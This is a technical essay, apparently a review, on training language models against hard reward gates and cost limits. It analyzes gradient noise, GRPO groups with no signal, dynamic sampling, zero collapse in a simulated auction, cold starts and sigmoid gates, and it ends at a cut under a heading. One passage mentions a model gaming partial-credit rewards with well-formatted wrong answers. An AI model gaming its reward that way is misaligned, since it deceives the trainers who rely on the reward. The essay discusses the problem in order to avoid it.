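The Llama model had probably reduced its cost further than the limit required. If the best policy were below the limit, λ would be zero and the model would be at least as helpful as when it started. Instead, its average helpfulness score fell by 1.20. The update rule may be partly responsible, because λ appears on the right-hand side and so grows faster than it shrinks. With Dai and colleagues' first-round settings (α = 0.01 and a starting λ of 1), 20 updates at an average cost of 5 would raise λ to about 16, while 20 updates at −5 would lower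 it only to 0.5. A model that begins over the limit can therefore build up a large penalty that then shrinks slowly.

Training can also fail to meet the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) ran Safe RLHF once at each of five limits between 0 and −12. The average cost met the limit at 0, −4 and −7 but not at −9 or −12. Their own method, which adds a safety margin to the limit during training, met all five.

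The prediction does better in simulated control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tests methods on six simulated tasks with a cost limit of 20. A method that adjusts λ in a similar way and has access to the true costs ended with average costs between 18.5 and 20.8. Methods that had to infer the constraint were less consistent, with averages from 3.4 to 28.2. So an average can settle near its limit when the training signal measures cost accurately. These averages don't show whether individual episodes also cluster near the limit.

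### What individual scores show

Three groups have plotted the costs of individual language-model responses, but none of them trained with a hard gate. In Dai and colleagues' plots, the original model's responses split almost evenly around a cost of 0, and responses shifted towards lower costs over three rounds of training. They scored the responses with a separate cost model based on data from all the rounds, so the zero line in the plots isn't the limit that any round of training used.

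Chittepu and colleagues come closer, because they plot costs from the same model they used in training, along with the cutoff of 0. There, too, the limit applied to the average. Their own method also changes the shape of the distribution, in a way that could look like settling just past the cutoff. It limits the average cost plus K standard deviations, so it penalizes spread. Their reward formula implies that once a response's cost is more than 1/K standard deviations below the average, making the response even safer lowers its reward. This pulls costs toward the average, wherever the cutoff is.

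A cost of 0 also may not mark the point where harm begins. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model partly to classify responses as harmful or harmless, which ties 0 to the boundary between the two. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the classification and trained only on comparisons between pairs of responses. Adding 5 to every cost would leave those comparisons unchanged, so nothing in their training ties 0 to that boundary.

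Peng and colleagues report the most relevant numbers, because their method penalizes only the positive part of each response's cost. The reward doesn't jump at 0, but as with a gate, a response gains nothing by lowering its cost further below 0. After this training, 96.08% of the Alpaca-7B model's responses had a cost of 0 or less, and the average cost over all responses was −13.85. Since the failing responses all had positive costs, the passing ones must have averaged below −14.4. The same calculation for Llama 3.2-3B puts the average for passing responses below −13.5.

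Typical passing responses were therefore far past the cutoff, which counts against the idea that a model always stops getting safer as soon as extra safety earns no more reward. But the average could hide a cluster of responses just past the cutoff. If a fifth of the passing responses had a cost of −0.5 and the rest −17.9, the average would still be about −14.4. The theory would predict such a mixture if only some prompts put helpfulness and safety in conflict. To detect it, researchers would need the full distribution of passing costs before and after training, separated by type of prompt.

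## Why does the learning signal vanish or turn noisy at a hard gate?

A policy can learn from a hard gate only if its rewards vary, either because some samples pass and others fail or because passing samples differ in quality. Without that variation, the gradient can be small, noisy or undefined. A small gradient barely changes the policy, even if we compute it exactly over every possible output. A noisy gradient estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one batch. An undefined gradient comes from a formula that divides zero by zero. More samples reduce noise but don't enlarge a small gradient.

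### A jump in the reward causes no bias

A step has no slope to follow, but the score-function gradient doesn't need one. The average reward is the sum of π(y) · R(y) over all outputs. Changing the policy's weights changes π but not R, so

∇ Σ π(y) · R(y) = Σ R(y) · ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇ log π(y)

The last step uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π. The reward only multiplies the other terms, so it can jump by any amount. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) rely on this to train a model that makes slides. Their reward includes pass/fail checks on the slides' code and ratings from another model, neither of which they can differentiate.

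The other common method differentiates the reward. Suppose the policy draws an action a = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. The method holds ε fixed and computes how the reward changes as μ moves. For a step reward, this derivative is zero everywhere except at the cutoff, where it doesn't exist and samples almost never land. Every sample therefore gives a gradient of zero, even though moving μ changes how often the policy passes. This estimate is wrong but has no noise, so more samples can't correct it. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) limits the method to continuous functions and recommends the score-function gradient for discontinuous ones.

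An abrupt edge in the policy can bias the score-function gradient, whereas an abrupt edge in the reward does not. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of an action drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, with a reward equal to the action. The average reward is θ/2, so the true gradient is ½, but the score-function formula gives −½ because it leaves out the new actions that become possible as θ grows. Language models don't normally have such an edge, because the softmax function that produces their token probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability.

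### One action and one cutoff

The bell-curve policy shows how small and how noisy an unbiased gradient can get. Let the reward be 1 if a ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, and let z = (μ − τ)/σ be the policy's average position relative to the cutoff, in standard deviations. The pass rate is Φ(z). Differentiating it with respect to μ gives the mean gradient:

φ(z)/σ

A single sample estimates this as R · (a − μ)/σ², which equals ε/σ for a pass and 0 for a failure. A sample passes when ε ≥ −z, so the average square of the estimate is the integral of ε² · φ(ε)/σ² from −z upwards. Integrating by parts gives

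(Φ(z) − z · φ(z))/σ²

The variance is this second moment minus the square of the mean. Averaging N independent samples divides the variance by N, so the signal-to-noise ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation) reaches 1 when

N = (Φ(z) − z · φ(z))/φ(z)² − 1

| z | Pass rate | Mean gradient, times σ | Samples for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 2 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 0.24 | 6 |
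| −2 | 2.3% | 0.054 | 44 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.0044 | 745 |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.00013 | 32,000 |

In every row, that many samples contain about one pass on average. Far below the gate, reducing the noise mostly means drawing samples until one passes, and until then the estimate is exactly zero. At z = −3, a passing sample's estimate is at least 3/σ, nearly 700 times the mean estimate.

When μ is at the cutoff, the mean gradient is 0.4/σ, so a policy with a tenth of the spread has ten times the gradient. A narrower policy keeps more of its outputs close to μ, so the same small shift in μ moves more of them across the cutoff. But moving μ from far below the cutoff to far above it raises the pass rate from 0 to 1 whatever σ is, so a gradient with a higher peak must fall off over a shorter distance. When μ is 0.3 below the cutoff, for example, the gradient is 0.38 at σ = 1, 0.044 at σ = 0.1 and about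 one ten-millionth at σ = 0.05.

Training usually adjusts the spread σ as well. The derivative of the pass rate with respect to σ is −z · φ(z)/σ, which is positive when the policy's mean is below the cutoff and negative when it is above. The gradient therefore widens a policy that mostly fails and narrows one that mostly passes. The narrowed policy then has little signal if its mean later falls below the cutoff.

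Language models use softmax policies, the simplest of which behaves similarly to a bell-curve policy. If it has two possible outputs and only one passes, the derivative of the pass rate p with respect to the passing output's logit is p · (1 − p), which is about 0.001 at p = 0.001.

### What a baseline can fix

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make the gradient estimate much less noisy, and it leaves the mean gradient unchanged because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) derives the baseline that minimizes the noise. For a single sample, it is the average reward with each output weighted by the squared length of its ∇ log π. In the bell-curve example, this is Φ(z) − z · φ(z). The standard choice is the plain average reward, here Φ(z), and Keane and Gao found that it usually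 does about as well.

The samples needed for a ratio of 1 are then:

| z | No baseline | Average reward | Best constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 44 | 42 | 38 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 297 | 42 | 38 |

A baseline removes most of the noise in the learning signal when a policy nearly always passes. Without one, each pass makes the actions the policy just took more likely, and most of these updates have to cancel out. A baseline removes very little noise when the policy nearly always fails, because most rewards are already zero and there is almost nothing to subtract.

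### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. If all of them fail a zero-out gate, every reward is zero, and so are the group's mean and standard deviation. The advantage is then 0/0, which *DSPO* (2025), a paper on training search agents, describes as "zero or undefined". Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's version of GRPO adds a small constant to the denominator, so the advantage is zero rather than undefined, but the reward still gives no gradient for the prompt.

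For a pass/fail reward, a group of G responses is silent in this way when all of them fail or all of them pass. If each passes independently with probability p, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With 16 responses per prompt, the chance that all pass or all fail, leaving no learning signal, is 85% at a pass rate of p = 0.01, 19% at p = 0.1 and almost zero at p = 0.5. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 512 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. If the pass rate were 1% on every prompt, only about 76 of the 512 would provide a learning signal. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam used groups of two. With a pass/fail reward and the same 1% pass rate, 98% of such groups would provide no signal.

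When a gate gives a quality score above the cutoff, fewer groups lack a learning signal, because responses that all pass can still differ in quality. Under a zero-out gate, a group has no signal only if every response fails, which happens with probability (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate and G is the group size. An override gate can also rank the failures, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies even tiny differences among failures, including those caused by errors in the gating model.

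If the objective includes a KL penalty, a group with no reward signal still affects training. Only the penalty contributes a gradient, so the update for that prompt pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

### One failure can hide the differences in quality

A mixed group has a signal, but nearly all of it may concern the gate. Suppose 15 of 16 responses pass, with quality scores averaging 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the last one fails and earns zero. The group's mean is 0.703. Its variance is

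(15/16) · 0.03² + (15/256) · 0.75² = 0.0008 + 0.0330 = 0.0338

so its standard deviation is 0.184. A 0.03 difference in quality is then worth 0.03/0.184, or about 0.16, in advantage. If all 16 had passed with the same spread, it would have been worth 1.0.

The failure can also reverse the direction of an update. A passing response with a quality of 0.72 would get an advantage of −1.0 in the all-pass group, because its quality is below the group's average. With one failure in the group, its advantage is +0.09, so training makes the response more likely instead of less.

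The effect depends on the size of the jump. If the failing response earned 0.14, as it might under an override gate, the same quality difference would be worth 0.20 instead of 0.16. With a fixed penalty of 0.5, it would be worth 0.10. Masking also remains common at high pass rates, since 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one failure when the pass rate is 95%.

It makes sense for a gate to take priority while failures are common, but this becomes a problem once the policy passes most of the time and the remaining improvement is in quality. Without the division by the standard deviation, the 0.03 difference would stay at 0.03 in both groups, so a failure elsewhere in the group would no longer shrink it. The failing response would still have an advantage of −0.70 and would affect the update far more than the quality differences within that group.

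### Noisy scores near the cutoff

The estimates so far assume that the gating model always gives the same output the same score. When it doesn't, a hard gate can amplify the error. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam estimate the noise in each of their model-based ratings at about 0.10, falling to about 0.03 after they average the ratings with more reliable checks. If a gate score with noise of 0.03 is centred on the cutoff and a pass earns 0.75, the response earns 0 or 0.75 with equal probability. The noise in its reward is then 0.375, more than twelve times the noise in the score. Far from the cutoff, the same score noise has almost no effect on the reward.

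Length limits are one example. By default, *DAPO*'s training setup cut off responses that exceeded a maximum length and penalized them, so sound reasoning could be penalized just for running slightly too long. Leaving these responses out of the loss raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36. *DAPO* attributes the improvement to less noise in the reward, but removing a direct penalty on long reasoning may also have helped.

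### When rewards barely differ

The bell-curve gradient was small when almost every sample failed, and the same holds more generally. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows that each component of the gradient is the covariance between the reward and the matching component of ∇ log π. A covariance can't exceed the product of their standard deviations in magnitude. If nearly all of a policy's outputs earn the same reward, the reward's standard deviation is small, so the gradient is small too unless ∇ log π varies enormously.

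Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for language models. For a single prompt,

size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output and γ is the most that a small change in the model's weights can move its next-token logits. The average reward doesn't appear, so a policy can get stuck at any level of reward. For a pass/fail gate, the standard deviation is √(p · (1 − p)). The bound is loose: at p = 0.001 the last factor is still 0.1, while the two-output policy above has a gradient of only 0.001.

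Razin and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty came only from having too few samples. They used classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they gave one label a reward of 1 and the rest −1. For some examples, the rewarded label wasn't one of the originals. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the same labels succeeded quickly. More samples wouldn't have helped, because the gradient was already exact.

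In a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs provably grows at least as fast as 1/(standard deviation of the reward)², while the time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of that quantity. At a pass/fail gate, lowering the starting pass rate from 1% to 0.01% would multiply the quantity by about 100 but only double its logarithm.

They found the same problem in text generation. On three of seven benchmark datasets, many prompts had rewards that were low and nearly constant across the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning improved rewards on those prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the average training reward was 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness did not improve it. A round of supervised training beforehand raised it to 0.54. A shorter round,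 with 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled examples, led to 96% of the reward reached with the full round. This supports Verma's advice to start with supervised examples when almost nothing passes.

Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't correct this imbalance either, because it rescales the gradient for the whole batch rather than for each prompt. Prompts with varied rewards therefore still dominate the update over prompts on which every attempt fails. If attempts fail the gate on only one type of request, the policy can remain almost untrained on that type while the overall reward rises.

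The 2023 experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, against six reward models put on a common scale. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. The variance of the rewards on the starting policy's outputs correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the rise in the larger model's reward. Six reward models are few for a correlation, but the effect is clear in one comparison. A reward model that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them nearly equal scores trained the policy more slowly than less accurate models with more varied scores.

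They also proved that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, because a reward can separate one policy's likely outputs but give all of another's nearly the same score. A gate is an extreme case, since a cutoff that half of one model's outputs pass gives that model a strong signal but may give none to a weaker model whose outputs all fall below it.

When a policy's outputs fall on both sides of the cutoff, a hard gate has the advantage of turning small differences in gate score into large differences in reward. But high reward variance doesn't mean the policy is learning about quality. In the group with 15 passes and one failure, differences in quality account for only 2.5% of the variance.

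### Throwing away the silent groups

*DAPO* discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step, called dynamic sampling, raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME score from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any of the five changes that together took the score from 30 to 50. Because dynamic sampling was added last, the experiment doesn't show how much it would help without the other four.

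Full batches reduce noise because every prompt in them contributes, but they don't help much with the hardest prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that *DAPO* uses the same group size for every prompt, so it mostly discards prompts the policy rarely solves and concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes drawing more responses for harder prompts instead.

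That can be expensive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of responses needed before a prompt has at least one pass and one failure:

1/(p · (1 − p)) − 1

If a trainer samples responses to a prompt until it has at least one pass and one fail, it needs on average 3 responses at a pass rate of 50%, about 10 at 10% and about 100 at 1%. Sampling in groups of 16 and discarding any group that is all passes or all fails takes about as many at a 1% pass rate. Only 15% of groups then contain both, so the trainer samples about 108 responses for each group it keeps.

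A policy that finds a rare pass may still learn from it slowly. GRPO and PPO cut a token's gradient to zero once updates have raised its probability by a set fraction, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 before the policy generates a new batch. *DAPO* raised the limit to 28%, and the AIME score went from 36 to 38.

Dynamic sampling had less favourable results in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of eight. It held back further gains once accuracy had peaked at around step 75, and each step took more computation. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only the poor ones. That doesn't match *DAPO*'s rule, which keeps or discards whole groups, so the reason for the different result is unclear.

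*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard prompts the filter increases the average size of the advantage more for wrong responses than for right ones. A right response to a hard prompt is nearly always in a mixed group, so the filter hardly changes the average for right responses. Most wrong responses are in silent groups, where their advantage is zero, so removing those groups raises the average for wrong responses. With 16 responses per group and a 1% pass rate, that average rises about sevenfold. The paper concludes that the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it has produced instead of reinforcing the rare right ones. But GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so in every group the filter keeps, the total weight on right answers still equals the total weight against wrong ones. The larger increase for wrong responses therefore doesn't establish the paper's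 conclusion on its own.

With a reward gate, the filter should also drop a group only when all its rewards are equal, not whenever all its samples pass. At a 95% pass rate, every sample passes in 44% of groups of 16. Differences in quality count in full in those groups, and dropping them would discard that signal.

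## Can a policy fall back below a gate and stay there?

A policy can fall back below a gate and stay there, at least in small simulations. After learning to clear the gate, it can move slightly too far and end up below the cutoff, where almost every sample earns zero and the rewards don't indicate how to get back above it. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) named this failure in *Zero Collapse* and produced it repeatedly in a simulated auction. Their experiments don't include a language model.

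Zero collapse differs from a cold start, in which the policy never passes the gate. The rewards look the same in both cases, but the remedies are different.

### Why falling is easier than climbing back

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A losing bid earns nothing, and a winning bid earns the item's value minus the bid. Profit therefore jumps when the bid passes the rival's, then falls as the bid rises further. The bid acts as the gate score, and it has the kind of conflict with quality that causes threshold hugging. The best bid is just above the rival's, so a policy that learns well moves towards the point where a slightly lower bid would lose and earn nothing.

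A single bad update can push the policy below the gate. The samples behind that update are informative, because winning bids earn different profits. After that, nearly every bid loses. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, weights each action by the return that followed it, so an episode with no wins contributes nothing to the update. If a batch contains only such episodes, the policy doesn't change, so it can't recover until it happens to sample a winning bid.

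How long a policy stays below the gate depends on how much its bids vary. Suppose the rival bids 5, the policy draws 250 bids per update, and its average bid has slipped to 4.5. If its bids have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 40 of the 250 still win, which gives the policy plenty to learn from. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a winning bid is five standard deviations above the average and occurs about once in 14,000 updates. Training tends to narrow the range of bids once a policy mostly passes, so a well-trained policy that falls below the gate can be harder to bring back above it than one early in training.

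Narrowing also makes the fall more likely. A narrower Gaussian policy has larger gradients near the cutoff, so at a fixed learning rate the updates can grow just as the policy nears it.

### Collapse in a simulated auction

In each episode, the policy bids in five auctions for advertising slots against a rival that always bids 5. It pays for each slot as it wins it, but receives the value of its slots only at the end. Kumar and colleagues give full details for only one state, in which a slot is worth 10. At that value, winning all five auctions at just over 5 each would earn nearly 25, which matches the maximum they report.

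The policy's initial bids average 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it starts by winning every auction and roughly breaking even. It has to bid lower to make a profit. Each epoch is 50 episodes followed by one update. Kumar and colleagues ran every setting with three random seeds, and ran this one for 500 epochs.

They compared REINFORCE with an actor-critic method, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward and uses its predictions to judge each action. They counted a run as collapsed if its average reward reached 5 in some epoch but was below 1 over the last 100 epochs. They called a collapse "delayed" if the reward still reached 5 after the first fifth of training, and "early" otherwise.

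| Algorithm | Learning rate | Outcome of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁷ | Three early collapses |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁶ | Two early collapses, one stuck at low reward |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁵ | None reached an average reward of 1 in any epoch |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁹ | Slow improvement, no collapse |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁸ | Three delayed collapses |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁷ | Three early collapses |

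The learning rates look tiny partly because the loss is a sum over all 250 bids, not an average. The actor-critic runs at 10⁻⁹ don't show that this rate is safe because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, they learned so slowly that they may not have reached the point where collapse becomes likely.

### What prevented it

Starting above the cutoff was necessary but not enough. With an ordinary random initialization, 23 of 27 runs had a cold start, earning exactly zero in every epoch. All 18 runs in the table started with winning bids, but 11 still collapsed. Placing the starting policy above the cutoff doesn't require knowing the cutoff exactly, only a rough estimate of the break-even bid.

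Controlling the size of each update worked better. Kumar and colleagues divided the gradient by its length, so no update could move the weights by more than a set distance. All 18 REINFORCE runs then kept a high reward (an average of at least 5 over the last 100 epochs) for 1,000 epochs. Six of the nine actor-critic runs did too, but one stayed low and two collapsed.

This rule prevents large steps, but it also lengthens small ones. Unless the gradient is almost exactly zero, every step has nearly the full permitted length, even when the gradient is a small one from a rare win. The longer steps could help a fallen policy recover, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of avoiding large steps.

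Another remedy changes the network's output layer. The original networks used ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, so it has no slope there. If an update pushes the average bid for some state into that flat part, even a winning sample can't raise it. Some of the collapses in the table may therefore be due as much to the output layer as to the auction. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), always has some slope. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for REINFORCE and 10⁻⁷ for the actor-critic, every run with softplus outputs kept a high reward.

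But softplus also makes the bid respond less to a given change in the weights, much as a lower learning rate would. The actor-critic results fit this explanation closely. With ReLU, the runs did not collapse at a learning rate of 10⁻⁹, collapsed late at 10⁻⁸ and collapsed early at 10⁻⁷. With softplus and twice as many epochs, the same three outcomes appeared at 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Softplus seems to have raised the learning rates at which the actor-critic collapses by a factor of about 100, without preventing collapse altogether.

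Adding a learned baseline had mixed results. It didn't change the outcome of any REINFORCE run in the table. With softplus outputs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the reward kept dropping out of the high range without a baseline, and adding one made those drops much rarer. At 10⁻⁴, adding one didn't prevent failure.

A baseline steers the policy away from losing bids only while the policy still wins sometimes. Once every bid loses, the bids all get about the same negative weight, and their effects on the policy average out to zero. The policy may drift, but nothing steers it back towards winning.

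Kumar and colleagues also combined bounded steps with softplus outputs. None of the 18 REINFORCE runs collapsed, and their rewards settled around 20 at the two larger step sizes. But five of the nine actor-critic runs improved substantially and then collapsed.

### Why some actor-critic runs still collapsed

A critic can be wrong about which side of the cutoff is better. Kumar and colleagues examined one actor-critic setting at epoch 224, about 20 epochs before the original run earned its last nonzero reward. In a state with two auctions left and one slot already won, they varied the policy's next bid from 0 to 10. They compared the critic's value for each bid with its true value under the current policy, estimated from 50,000 simulated final bids.

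The true value rose from about 10 just below the cutoff to about 15 just above it. The critic's implied value fell from about 0 to about −5.

The timing of costs and rewards explains both numbers. A win at just over 5 costs 5 immediately and raises the final payment from 10 to 20, so it is worth 15, compared with 10 for a loss. But the critic estimated future reward at about zero after either outcome, so the immediate cost made winning look 5 points worse than losing. Updates based on these estimates favour losing bids, and smaller steps only make the policy move towards those worse bids more slowly.

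This doesn't show that the critic started the collapse, because the critic's error could also be a result of it. In the state tested, the policy had already fallen almost entirely below the cutoff. After losing the current auction, it could expect a final reward of 10.013, only 0.013 more than the value of the slot it already held. Winning the last auction at just over 5 would add nearly 5, so the policy was probably winning it only about 0.3% of the time. A critic trained on mostly losing episodes would tend to predict zero. The diagnostic also covers only one state in one run, which was an inexact repeat of the original.

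### Would this happen to a language model?

The auction is a toy problem. The policy network has four hidden layers of four units each, and the rival never changes its bid. Kumar and colleagues didn't test trust-region methods such as TRPO, or the related PPO, which aim to limit how much each update changes the policy's action probabilities. Their own rule limits only the change in the weights, and a small change in weights can still move many bids across the cutoff.

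Language-model training often includes a KL penalty, which still acts when every reward is zero. The auction lacks this safeguard. If the reference policy passes the gate reasonably often, the penalty pulls the policy back above the cutoff. An override gate can also help, because it still ranks the failures. The critic's error can occur in PPO but not in GRPO, which has no critic. The closest match to the auction would be a zero-out gate with no KL penalty, on a task where the best outputs barely pass.

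### When the gate never opens

Trainers can recover a collapsed run by going back to an earlier checkpoint that passed the gate and continuing with smaller steps, but a cold start has no such checkpoint. Verma describes his first serious reinforcement-learning run as a cold start. The task was too hard for the model, so every attempt failed and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. He now checks that early groups contain both passes and failures, and decides before launch when to stop a run that has produced neither a reward nor a mixed group.

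A string of zero rewards can have other causes. When Verma trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle, a 256-token limit cut off every response. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced truncation to about 3%, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. In another case, a 32-billion-parameter model earned zero on about 70% of its training steps, and Verma drafted an order to stop the run. But on the steps where some attempts succeeded, the average reward was 0.48, and the model was steadily improving.

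A correctness gate can make a cold start worse because it also withholds the other rewards, such as those Verma gave his search agent for good search behaviour. He therefore advises trying supervised warm-up, partial credit or a curriculum before adding a gate.

Verma suggests warming up the model on a few hundred worked solutions, enough for it to produce answers the grader can read. The case for this is fairly strong, since supervised training also fixed the stalled runs of Razin and colleagues.

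Partial credit can get a policy past a gate that a pass/fail reward can't, but it may not be enough by itself. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs for puzzles that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Rewarding only programs that passed every test taught it nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

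Sun and colleagues used the partial-credit model as the starting point for training on the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, under 1% of programs passed every test, and then the success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. Those 450 steps probably included a few full passes, since each step used 768 programs and even a 0.01% pass rate would have produced about 35 in total. The same warm-up failed on a harder type of puzzle, where the model never passed every test.

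Partial credit also gives the model a new way to exploit the reward. Verma warns that if a model can earn points for formatting alone, it may learn to write well-formatted wrong answers. He advises giving credit for intermediate steps only when each one can be checked reliably.

A curriculum avoids that problem by changing the tasks instead of the reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. At first, the model never succeeded. A standard GRPO variant and three methods intended for sparse rewards all failed.

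Two of those methods score each reasoning step by how much it raises the success rate of further attempts. When every attempt fails, that score is also zero, so it adds no information to the final reward. For one of the two methods, Prakash and Buvanesh tried making these attempts with stronger models that could solve 65% or 85% of the graphs. At least half the steps then received a nonzero score, but the policy often ended up repeating characters or words.

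Adding an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes let the model learn these easier graphs and then the harder ones, with no change to the algorithm. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to check two branches and then answer. Graphs with two-node branches didn't help either. Training on all four sizes together worked, so a designer doesn't necessarily have to identify the right difficulty in advance.

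Sun and colleagues found that the type of intermediate puzzle matters as well as its difficulty. They compared two sets that were about equally hard. Practice at matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, which also involved finding patterns, but practice at reading the colours as binary numbers left the model with a low pass rate on them.

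## What changes when the gate is a sigmoid, a hinge or a barrier?

Replacing a hard gate with a smoother one changes where the best policy falls relative to the cutoff, and a badly chosen smooth gate can leave it on the failing side. With a narrow sigmoid gate, the best policy is slightly past the cutoff. With a hinge penalty, it is exactly at the cutoff if the penalty is steep enough. With a log barrier, it is some distance inside the passing region.

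The derivations below use the same conflict as before, h = H − c(s − τ), where H is the quality at the cutoff and c is the quality lost per unit of gate score. The policy "settles" at the gate score with the highest reward, where the best policy concentrates as β goes to zero. With a hard zero-out gate, that score is τ.

### A sigmoid gate

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A sigmoid gate multiplies quality by it:

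R = σ((s − τ)/T) · h

The width T sets how gradually the gate opens. The gate is half open at the cutoff, 73% open one width above it, and 95% open three widths above it.

Raising the gate score slightly opens the gate further, which adds reward at the rate σ(1 − σ)h/T. It also lowers quality, which costs cσ. The policy settles where the two are equal, and dividing both by σ gives

1 − σ = cT/h

The gate therefore stays slightly closed at the optimum. To find the settling point, write z for the distance past the cutoff in widths, (s − τ)/T. The condition becomes

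z + eᶻ = H/(cT) − 1

The left side always rises with z, so there is exactly one solution. With H = 1 and c = 0.1, it gives:

| Gate width T | Distance past the cutoff | How far the gate is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 94% |
| 1.7 | 2.18 | 78% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | −5.67 | 36% |

As the gate widens, the policy first moves further above the cutoff, then back down and below it. Its margin above the cutoff is largest, at about 0.22 · H/c, when T = 0.17 · H/c. At T = H/(2c), the policy sits exactly on the cutoff, and any wider gate leaves it below. With H, c and T all equal to 1, it settles 0.57 below the cutoff.

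A designer can't choose a safe width without some idea of c, which varies between prompts. With H = 1 and T = 0.5, the gate works on prompts where c is less than 1. It fails where c is greater than 1, which is where safety and helpfulness conflict most, as in the earlier question about mixing household chemicals. On the soup recipe, where c is about zero, the sigmoid gate keeps rewarding a higher gate score, whereas a hard gate would give no extra reward above its threshold.

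Penalizing failure makes a wide gate safer. If the policy receives a penalty p when the gate is closed, the reward is σh − (1 − σ)p, which equals σ(h + p) − p. The formula for the settling point is the same as before, with H + p in place of H. With H, c and T equal to 1, a penalty of 3 moves the policy from 0.57 below the cutoff to 0.79 above it.

A narrow sigmoid also has most of the hard gate's learning problem. Ten widths below the cutoff, the gate's value is only 0.005% of its maximum, so outputs that fail by at least that much earn almost identical rewards.

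### A hard gate with a random cutoff

A sigmoid gate pays the same on average as a hard gate whose cutoff is drawn at random. Suppose the trainer draws a new cutoff τ′ for each response from a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, centred on τ with scale T. The probability that the cutoff falls at or below a score s is

P(τ′ ≤ s) = σ((s − τ)/T)

The hard gate gives a reward of h when τ′ ≤ s and zero otherwise, so its average reward is σ((s − τ)/T) · h, the same as the sigmoid gate's reward. The score-function gradient is proportional to the reward, so the average gradient is also the same for both gates.

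The policy keeps a margin because the next cutoff can't be predicted. It gives up some quality to reduce the risk of missing that cutoff. The bidder in the previous section's auction would also keep a margin if the rival's bid varied, because it could no longer bid just above a known price.

The random version is noisier because it still gives either the full reward or none near the cutoff, so computing the sigmoid is a better way to get a soft gate.

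But many trainers may already have a random cutoff without intending one. If a gating model gives the same response a slightly different score each time, a hard gate on that score behaves on average like a soft one. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 gives a gate close to a sigmoid with T = 0.018. With H = 1 and c = 0.1, the policy would settle about 0.09 past the cutoff. The noise softens the gate only if it changes each time the model scores a response, because an error repeated on the same response doesn't average out.

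The equivalence also fails under GRPO, which divides rewards by their group's standard deviation. This rescales each random draw differently, so averaging the rescaled rewards doesn't give the same result as rescaling the average reward.

### Adding log-sigmoids

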